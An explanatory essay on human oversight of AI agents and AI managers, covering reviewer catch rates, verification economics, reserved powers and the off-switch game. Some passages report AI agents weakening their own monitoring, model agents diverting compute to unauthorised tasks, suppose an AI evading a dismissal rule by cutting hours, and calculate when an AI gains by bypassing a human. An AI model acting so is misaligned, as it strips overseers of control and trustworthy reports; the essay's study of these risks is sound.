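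A better AI strengthens the case against giving people the last word. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Nobody has tested people with this model, but if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of cases between people and the AI would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about one case in seven.

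Dividing cases this way requires an AI whose stated confidence is accurate. The researchers could adjust GPT-4o's probabilities because they had thousands of statements with known answers. An employer has no similar list of warnings known to be deserved or undeserved. Under this arrangement, if the AI manager is confident about the three late arrivals, it would send the warning without anyone looking at it.

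*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three increasingly demanding standards for overseers: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving "synergy", where people and AI together do better than either alone. A supervisor who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if he or she stopped the rare disastrous decision. But the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were decisions of that kind, and the testers let most of them through.

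### What experienced users do

People who oversee an agent every day might get better at it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how users of Claude Code changed their habits with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

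Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are targeting their supervision better. Anthropic's internal figures are consistent with this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

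The same figures could also mean that people supervise less. Even experienced users interrupted only 9% of turns, and nobody knows how many of the other 91% contained a mistake. Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching errors. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had all the help they needed in 7%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered newcomers towards approving each action.

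The experienced users were also unusual. The data on experience cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

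Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights users' 93% approval rate, but says their behaviour is more complicated than "nobody reviews anything". The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review requests, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval. The August experiment is more informative because every tester faced a command they should have refused. If people who approve actions one at a time stop only about one dangerous command in seven, experienced users give up little protection when they abandon that practice. But this doesn't show that watching the AI and interrupting it works any better.

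### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". Overseers need to know the work, follow what is happening and think critically. When an AI does the work, they get less practice at all three, so their skills fade, and people new to the job may never acquire them. As the AI improves, the failures that call for a person become rarer and harder, and the person handling them is less prepared. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

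Developers train many AI systems on human feedback and may treat an approval as a sign of success. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training could reward an agent for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Its mistakes would then become harder to see while its overseers were also getting worse at looking for them.

Long experience with automation makes the general argument plausible, but the evidence they cite on AI agents is weaker. It includes a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were writing rather than overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors somebody catches. They also cite developers' own accounts of boredom and drifting attention. These accounts show that the problem exists but may exaggerate how common it is, because people who are coping well have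 less reason to write about it. The training loop is a hypothesis, and they present it as one.

Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but fatigue or habit is a better explanation than skill loss, because people do not lose a professional skill within hours. A break might fix either. Loss of situation awareness also differs from skill loss, because a supervisor can recover it by going back to the warehouse floor. To demonstrate lasting skill loss, researchers would have to test overseers without AI before and after months in the job, and compare them with colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves. The experiments pooled in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish how working with AI affects skills in the long run.

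People may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan the user may not have followed. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people's skills will fade.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support overseers. One is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which prevents anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance on the AI. The practice might not help people like the fact-checkers, who already trusted themselves too much.

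Medical trials suggest that changing when doctors consult an AI is not enough to make the two together outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and others, in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

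Explanations have a mixed record. In *AutoAnalysis*, they were associated with larger gains over unaided people. But in an experiment by Jabbour and others, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. A possible reason for the difference, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A link to the terminal's fault log would probably help the warehouse supervisor more than a paragraph about why punctuality matters.

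An employer can also plant known errors among the AI's proposals and count how many the supervisor catches. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can reveal much that approval rates hide. A handful is enough to identify a very weak reviewer. Someone who catches 13.6% of errors would miss all of five planted ones about half the time, compared with about three times in 10,000 for someone who catches 80%. The experiment did not test whether people become more careful after learning what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use against the people doing the checking.

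Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, and rotating people back into the work could preserve their skills. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands when they were fresh, so even after a break that restored them completely, they would still miss more than four out of five.

Deliberate friction means making people stop and think before an important action goes ahead. Permission requests are one form of friction, but users who get too many of them switch them off. People may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. That doesn't prove that users catch more errors in plans, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

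People can also reduce the number of requests by setting rules in advance about what an agent may do. But in the first sample (94 participants) of the experiment on overreaching agents, those who wrote such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. They also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that they still had to decide on under their rules, though these were not a random selection. Better rules might have worked, but people who cannot recognize a bad action when they see it may also struggle to anticipate one.

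Automated checks can take over part of the job of catching mistakes. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943. But an automated check works only if it can catch mistakes that the AI manager misses, and the models in Andon Labs' hiring replays all agreed with Luna.

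### Looking beyond the single decision

Most of these remedies try to improve how well a person checks one proposal at a time. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI's report on a particular patient. They developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and argue that effective oversight often needs at least two other layers.

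Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many decisions and changing the system or the way people use it. In a hospital, a system designer might notice that an AI's performance is drifting and retrain it. In the warehouse, an analyst could find that the AI had proposed 30 warnings for the same morning, which no supervisor would see from a single worker's record. Only systemic oversight could reveal the fault in the Minecraft experiment's rule-based manager, which gave almost nobody the top rating. This kind of oversight does not depend on someone staying alert through a long queue, but it usually comes too late for the first people affected.

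Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who requires developers to retrain a model because of patients' reports. A compliance officer at the warehouse could order the firm to withdraw all 30 warnings and connect the AI to the terminal's fault log. The officer would first have to hear about the problem from the analyst or a worker who complained.

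## How much checking an organisation can afford

Checking an AI manager's decisions takes people's time, which the employer has to pay for. The number of mistakes people catch therefore depends on how many decisions they have time to check and how well they check them.

### A staffing calculation

Suppose an AI manager makes 10,000 decisions a day about shifts, ratings, warnings and pay, and a person needs six minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours a day, which requires 125 reviewers working eight hours each. If the AI makes ten decisions a day about each worker, it manages 1,000 workers, so the firm needs one reviewer for every eight workers. With that many reviewers, the firm might gain little by replacing its human managers with AI.

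Checking a random 5% of decisions takes 50 hours, about a day's work for six reviewers. If they spot 60% of the bad decisions they check, their chance of catching any given bad decision is 5% × 60%, or 3%.

Reviewers do much better with a fault that recurs. If a broken clock-in terminal leads to 100 undeserved warnings, and each has a 97% chance of getting past the reviewers, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.97^100). The firm can then look for the others and withdraw them. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring faults that the firm can put right afterwards, but it will almost always miss a rare mistake that nobody can undo, such as sending a worker's medical records to the whole staff.

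Even the 95% is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers have an independent 60% chance of recognising each faulty warning. If they always recognise 60% of the kinds of fault and never the other 40%, the probability falls to just under 60%. Adding a reviewer who knew about the terminal would raise it, while more repetitions or more reviewers of the same sort would hardly help.

A firm can check every decision it knows to be irreversible. Checking 100 a day takes ten hours, a little more than one person's working day. But the firm has to identify all of these decisions in advance.

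### More decisions for the same reviewers

AI also makes it cheap to produce more work that needs checking. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of work that an organisation can check:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that software can do mechanically, V is the reviewers' total capacity, G is the number of items, and κ is the human capacity each item uses. If software does a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the organisation checks 60%. If the number of items then doubles, it checks 40%. If software can do all the checking (m = 1), the organisation checks 100% however many items there are.

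A more accurate AI may not reduce harmful approvals if the number of applications also grows. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Gan also examines ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewing kept up with submissions. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, and the number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021. From 2025 the conference achieved this partly by requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words to 439 after 2022, and reviewers were slightly less confident in 2026 than in 2019, though Gan does not claim that growth caused either change. An employer would find the conference's solution hard to copy, because each new paper comes with authors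 who can be recruited as reviewers, whereas an AI manager's extra decisions don't come with extra people to check them.

### Four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this shortage of checking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and automation pays once this cost is below the human wage. The other cost is

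cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ reviewer's experience

A firm can afford to verify a task if this cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for checking. The two comparisons produce four zones, which might look like this in a shop:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Reordering milk |
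| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Choosing whom to hire |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Stocking shelves |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Winning the trust of regular customers |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect it to widen because computing power can grow industrially, while people take years to build experience. However, the gap can be a misleading measure of danger. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 60% are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But if only 35% of tasks are both, another 25% are in the runaway risk zone, meaning they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk depends on the size of this zone.

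Catalini and colleagues' cost to verify also differs greatly from the six minutes in the staffing example, because it depends on how long a mistake takes to show up. If a bad milk order shows up after a day and a bad hire after 180 days, the same reviewer's cost of verifying the hire is 180 times as high by their measure. They argue that the reviewer is responsible for the outcome for all 180 days, even though the check itself is much shorter, and that somebody has to pay for this risk. If a salaried reviewer loses nothing when a hire goes wrong, the firm's cost is closer to six minutes of pay, though six minutes may not be enough to tell whether the hire was a good one.

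### Why a firm may skip a check worth making

Suppose a check takes six minutes of a reviewer's time and costs $4, one decision in 100 is bad, and each bad decision does $1,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad decisions prevents an average of $6 of damage per check, so the check is worth making. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the damage and its workers and customers bear the rest, the check saves the firm 60 cents. The firm will skip the check unless it bears at least two-thirds of the damage, which liability rules could require.

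Catalini and colleagues call the harm that builds up this way a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unverified work can meet every target until its faults appear. They add that firms benefit from tools and safety knowledge that others develop, so each has a reason to let others pay for them.

This conclusion requires only that firms escape part of the cost of their mistakes. The paper's starker prediction, a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and little real value, depends on stronger assumptions. In the model, AI work that nobody can afford to verify adds nothing to useful output, even if it is correct. In the staffing example, by contrast, 99 decisions in 100 would be right whether or not anybody checked them.

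*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to an unauthorised task that earns the agents a good score. Firms can pay for verification to discourage this. If all firms verify more, however, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. More verification alone therefore does not always leave people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces the risk of a loss that affects everybody. The model implies that a regulator should look at how much AI firms install as well as how much they verify.

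### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that if AI takes over juniors' tasks, there will be fewer experienced people to check its work later, because people learn to check work partly by doing that work themselves. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

In the simplest version of the model, a profession's experience settles at its members' yearly practice divided by the fraction of experience they lose each year. Suppose they lose 10% a year and AI takes over half of the practice. Experience eventually falls by half, which doubles the cost to verify. But after five years experience has fallen by only about a fifth, so a firm could cut junior jobs for years before it noticed any shortage of reviewers.

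The result depends on how reviewers' pay changes with experience. In one extension, pay rises faster than experience, so more experienced reviewers cost more per check. Taken literally, this extension implies that losing them would make verification cheaper, the opposite of the main result.

Experts may also train the AI systems that replace them, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the correction becomes training data for the next system. Refusing the work achieves little, because another lawyer can supply the same knowledge and take the fee. The speed of this process is an assumption of the model, not a measurement. The same corrections could help developers build better AI checkers, which would lower the cost to verify.

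Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a substitute for junior work. They concede that such practice can teach people only what is already known, because an AI could learn any task that developers can simulate perfectly.

### What has happened to junior hiring

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than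 dismissing more.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

Remote work is another possible cause. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. Fortune reports that entry-level hires fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home. Analysed separately, AI and remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires. When both are included in the analysis, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often becomes indistinguishable from zero. Lambert and Schindler suggest that juniors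 are harder to supervise and train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work, so the dispute is unresolved.

Other evidence is mixed too:

- In South Korea, job postings in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), which warns that it is hard to show that AI was the cause.
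- American employers planned in spring 2026 to hire 5.6% more graduates from that year's class, after planning a 2.4% cut the previous autumn, according to a survey cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).
- In a survey of managers for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the task was more complex.
- Gan found that American office occupations with more hands-on production and less judging of results had grown more slowly since 2012, with no clear break after 2022.

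The size of the fall in junior hiring matters more to the supply of reviewers than its cause, because people who are never hired gain no experience, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the cause. A firm that stopped hiring juniors because of remote work could bring them back by training them better, while one that replaced them with AI would have to pay for work it no longer needs.

None of these studies shows that checking has got worse. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses official American data and notes that such data do not show what training people received or how their careers turned out. Gan calls the prediction about future reviewers untested, because the juniors missing from today's workforce would not have become senior for years.

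### Letting AI do the checking

AI might make up for the shortage by helping to check its own output. Anthropic's automated check, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on AI-generated work with planted errors. Even combined reviews from different models identified only 56.7% of the errors.

Even a checker this imperfect would greatly improve the results in the staffing example. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily decisions are bad. Six people checking at random stop about three of them. An AI that reads all 10,000 might flag 57 of the bad decisions and 396 (4%) of the good ones. The same six people can manage to examine these 453 decisions, which takes about 45 hours in total. If they still recognise 60% of the faults they see, they stop 34 bad decisions instead of three.

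AI can also help the reviewers. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI output. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. People relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Speed alone has some value, because if the six reviewers needed three minutes per decision instead of six, they could check a random 10% of decisions and would have a 6% chance of catching a single bad one.

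The main objection is that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, as the models in Andon Labs' hiring replays seemed to. Catalini and colleagues assume that this problem is severe, and several studies have measured it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

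A checker bought from another company can still make some of the same mistakes as the AI it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places, even when they came from different companies. Some of these apparent errors may come from the human ratings used as the standard, since the raters sometimes disagreed.

Shared blind spots are a strong argument against adding a third or a ninth AI checker, but a weaker one against the first. If the checker flagged only 20 of the AI manager's 100 mistakes, the six reviewers would still stop 12, four times as many as by sampling alone. But they would never see the other 80, and the low number of flags would make the system look safe. A firm that uses an AI checker therefore also needs people to examine a random sample of what the checker passes. Where possible, it should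 also use mechanical checks that involve no AI judgement, such as comparing each worker's pay with the hours on the timesheet.

### When workers choose how much to check

In practice, the worker rather than the firm often decides how carefully to check the AI's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Workers in the model have no biases and know how good the AI is. They choose the option that is best for them, weighing the rewards of success and the penalties for failure against their own effort.

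In the paper's main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. Handing the task over without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 for the worker. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will therefore do the task personally if the burden of the effort is less than 1.4, and otherwise leave it to the AI unchecked. Near that threshold, a small increase in effort can move such a worker from doing the whole task to handing it over unchecked.

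The employer has more at stake than the worker, since success is worth 26 more to it than failure, and it bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. If that cost is 2, the worker gains 0.6 by handing the task over. The employer saves 0.6 but loses 2.6 from the lower accuracy, so it is 2 worse off.

A more accurate AI can lower overall accuracy. Suppose the effort of doing a task costs a worker 1, which is low enough that the worker does it personally, with 75% accuracy. If the AI's accuracy then rises from 65% to 70%, handing over the task costs the worker 0.7, so the worker hands it over and overall accuracy falls to 70%. Workers who are good at spotting errors check the AI's output instead, and they can become more valuable to the employer.

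Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a radiologist who read 38 cases. The radiologist was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. This fits the pattern of people saving effort but losing accuracy. However, the drop in accuracy amounts to only two cases, and Huang and colleagues use the data to show how to fill in the model's numbers, not to test it.

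In the model, a wider range of workers check if employers can observe checking and reward it directly. A review therefore costs more than six minutes' wages, because the firm must also pay enough to make careful checking worthwhile for the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that this extra payment rises as AI becomes more accurate.

### Overseer as an occupation

Oversight could become a lasting occupation, but probably a small one. With the figures in the staffing example, ten million workers under AI managers would need about 62,500 reviewers to check 5% of decisions, or one for every 160 workers. Checking every decision would take 1.25 million reviewers, and few firms would pay for that unless the law required it. AI checkers would let the smaller group of reviewers catch more mistakes, so using them would not necessarily create more jobs.

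Reviewers hired to catch errors that AI misses will keep their jobs only while they can still catch them. But Gan assumes that some human evaluation will always remain, because people cannot fully delegate certification and legal responsibility. Firms could therefore keep reviewers on to take the blame after they have stopped improving decisions. Catalini and colleagues expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few firms that guarantee AI's work and can cover the losses when it fails.

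A small occupation also needs few recruits. If each of the six reviewers needs five years of practice and then stays for ten, the firm must keep about three people in training at any time. A firm with 1,000 workers can afford to pay three juniors to do work that an AI could do. The harder problem is that a rival can hire them once they are trained, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

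## Powers that humans can reserve, and when they work

A firm that cannot check most of its AI manager's decisions can still keep the most important ones for people. A reserved power is a decision that an organisation's rules keep for humans. The rules might let the AI arrange shifts but leave dismissals to a person. The rules need to be specific, because different people can hold the rights to propose, approve, redirect or stop something. Zheng and colleagues note that a critic may identify a problem without the authority to stop the work.

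To use a reserved power, people need information about the decision, time to act on it, and a workable fallback if they say no.

| Reserved power | Information | Time | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing the goal | Patterns across many decisions, including side effects | Enough to correct the goal before much harm builds up | An earlier goal to restore |
| Spending limits | The total of everything the AI has committed the firm to | None, if payment software enforces the limit | A way to buy essentials while a large order waits |
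| Approval of irreversible acts | Which acts nobody can undo, and what they would do | A pause before each act | A safe way to wait |
| Veto | The decision and its alternatives | Notice before the decision takes effect | Another workable plan |
| Dismissal of staff | The full record and the worker's own account | Enough for an investigation | Cover for the worker's shifts |
| Replacement of the AI | How well another system handles the firm's own cases | Enough to test the new system | Another supplier, and records its system can read |
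| Return to human operation | The current state of orders, shifts and promises | Very little, if the AI has failed | People who can still run the business |

### Setting the goal

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists what a person should settle before an agent starts work: its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules give no answer, and when it must hand a decision back. The paper's example is an AI secretary for the head of a research group. The secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full, but over a week it mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would object, but she cannot see the problem in any single refusal, so she has to look at the whole week before she can correct the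 goal.

Her correction then has to reach the running agent. If it takes effect only after a long retraining, or sits in a policy document that the agent never reads, her power over the goal is a formality. A board's annual review is also a formality if its AI manager makes 10,000 decisions a day, since the AI would make over 3.6 million between reviews. Baum and colleagues argue that people should postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot meet such requirements.

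### Limits, approvals and vetoes

A spending limit needs less attention than the other powers because payment software can enforce it without anyone watching. A limit written only in the AI's instructions works only if the AI follows them. The limit also has to cover totals, because a cap of $500 per purchase blocks a $5,000 order but allows ten orders of $500. Nor does such a cap cover overtime that the AI has promised employees. Agents can also pass work to other agents, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions each time they do. Even a well-designed limit won't restrain spending if somebody raises it whenever the AI reaches it.

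The same paper would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but not for high-stakes ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes letting an agent act alone only if the probability that an act complies with all the rules is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the act. A firm might require 90% for reordering stock and 99.9% for sending out personal records. An agent that was 95% sure in both cases would place the order but ask before sending the records. Like any method that sorts cases by an AI's confidence, this works only if the probabilities are accurate.

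Approval also fails when acts that look harmless one at a time add up to harm. The AI secretary might forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a good reason to see it. A person who approved each email separately could easily miss how widely the manuscript had spread.

An overloaded reviewer causes delays if the AI must wait for approval, but lets mistakes through if the AI can act unless someone vetoes it. Both powers are weaker when the reviewer has no fallback. If the AI publishes Saturday's rota on Friday evening and the manager has no other rota, rejecting it leaves the shop without staff, so the manager will probably accept a bad one. Neither power covers what the AI never proposes, such as the warnings that Andon Market's AI manager failed to give.

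### Dismissing staff

A reviewer who sees only the file the AI put together may miss something important, as the forgotten warnings at Andon Market showed. The reviewer therefore also needs time to hear from the worker and colleagues.

An AI that controls the rota can also get round this power by cutting a worker's hours until the worker leaves, without recommending dismissal. A firm that reserves dismissals for people should therefore also reserve large cuts in hours or pay.

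### Replacing the AI or doing without it

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of who set its goals, so an owner who can revoke or override those goals is still in charge. But the owner can formally keep that authority after it has become impractical to use. Over time, an AI manager may become hard to replace because it has learned things that nobody else knows, such as which suppliers deliver late and what it has promised staff about holidays. A firm can keep replacement realistic by storing such records outside the AI and testing other systems on the firm's past cases. Even then, the new system may miss the same problems as the old one.

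Keeping the option to return to human operation is expensive because the firm has to pay for people it hopes not to need. Suppose an AI directs 1,000 workers and a human manager could direct 20. If the AI fails, the firm needs 50 managers at once. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that developers should specify in advance how people will take back control. They say developers now bury such decisions in prompts and software settings.

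A firm could practise taking over from the AI by having people run operations for one working day a month, or about 5% of the time. This would reveal missing passwords, out-of-date contact lists and forgotten skills. A firm that has never tried this does not know whether its people can still take over.

### Tracking and tracing

A long list of reserved powers does not establish that anyone is in control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that involving a person does not guarantee effective control if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that such control must meet.

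Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different. In one example of a tracking failure, software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies in photographs was actually relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results under familiar conditions therefore do not establish tracking.

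Tracing means that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to be present at each decision, so a board could satisfy both by setting goals and limits in advance. Suppose a board meets once a month and its AI makes 300,000 decisions between meetings. After a robbery, the directors decide that nobody should close a shop alone. If the AI tracks this reason, the next rota will have two people at closing time in every shop, even if the wage budget is tight. If it schedules two people only when there is money to spare, it is responding to the budget, much as the software responded to snow. The board could test this by lowering the budget in a simulation and checking the rota.

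The tracing condition requires at least one person who both understands the AI and accepts responsibility for it. The company fails this condition if the directors accept responsibility without understanding the AI, while an engineer understands it but thinks only the directors have to answer for it.

Baum and colleagues add that people who set an agent's goals and limits should have to answer for harm within their area of responsibility even if they did nothing wrong, because they could have taken precautions. Answering here means giving reasons, which may show that they do not deserve blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds instead that nobody has to answer for harm they could not have foreseen. Baum and colleagues' stricter rule gives a board more reason to inspect its AI. The rule would be unfair to directors who could not inspect or change the system, but the paper does not count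 merely formal checks as oversight.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee that workers are treated well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can meet both of their conditions for such control while pursuing bad goals, and their definition does not specify whose reasons the system should track. A board that wanted to exploit its staff could have meaningful control over an AI that did so, even if the staff had no control over it.

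### A veto the board cannot afford

A board may have the information, time and legal right to overrule its AI but be unable to afford the financial losses that would follow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to become better and faster than people at business decisions, so that firms with strict human oversight lose ground to rivals that hand over control. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which boards reject their AIs' advice and their companies' share prices plummet because the AIs had a much better strategy.

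Suppose an AI recommends telling staff their shifts only a day in advance, which would save the firm $1 million a year. The directors dislike what this would do to workers and would give up as much as $2 million to avoid it. If no other firm adopts the plan, vetoing it costs $1 million, so they veto it. If rivals adopt the plan and cut their prices, a veto also costs $3 million in lost business, and the directors accept the plan because the total of $4 million is more than they will give up. The directors of every firm might prefer that nobody adopted the plan, but none will refuse it alone. A rule that applied to all the firms would remove the $3 million loss and bring the cost of refusing back to $1 million, which the directors are willing to pay.

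This is a prediction, not an observed result. It assumes that the AI's advice is much better than the board's own judgement and that competitors follow similar advice. A board could also probably overrule its AI occasionally without seriously harming the company, even if doing so every week would.

A common reply is that shareholders already control companies, even though most of them know little about the daily operations. The companies still largely serve their interests, and shareholders can sell their shares, replace directors and read audited accounts. If overruling the AI makes the share price fall, the board may have been wrong about what the owners wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that handing decisions to an AI that shares people's goals could increase their effective control, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. It also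 argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

The reply is strongest where owners can measure what they want, as they can with profit. It is weaker for the directors in the example, who wanted to protect workers at some cost to profit. It also assumes that owners would find out if the AI stopped serving them. Shareholders today rely on auditors and rival managers who understand the business. If those people came to depend on similar AIs, owners would have fewer independent ways to check whether the AI was serving them.

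### Would an AI let people switch it off?

Every reserved power depends on the AI respecting it. In 2026, AI agents reportedly weakened the monitoring that people had set up to watch them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. The AI aims to benefit the person but is unsure whether a particular action would do so. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either approve the action or switch the AI off.

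Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who always knows what is best would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone instead of acting at once.

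Now suppose the person chooses wrongly at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − ε) − 4ε = 6 − 10ε. That value is 5 at an error rate of 10% and 2 at 40%, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the AI does better by bypassing the person.

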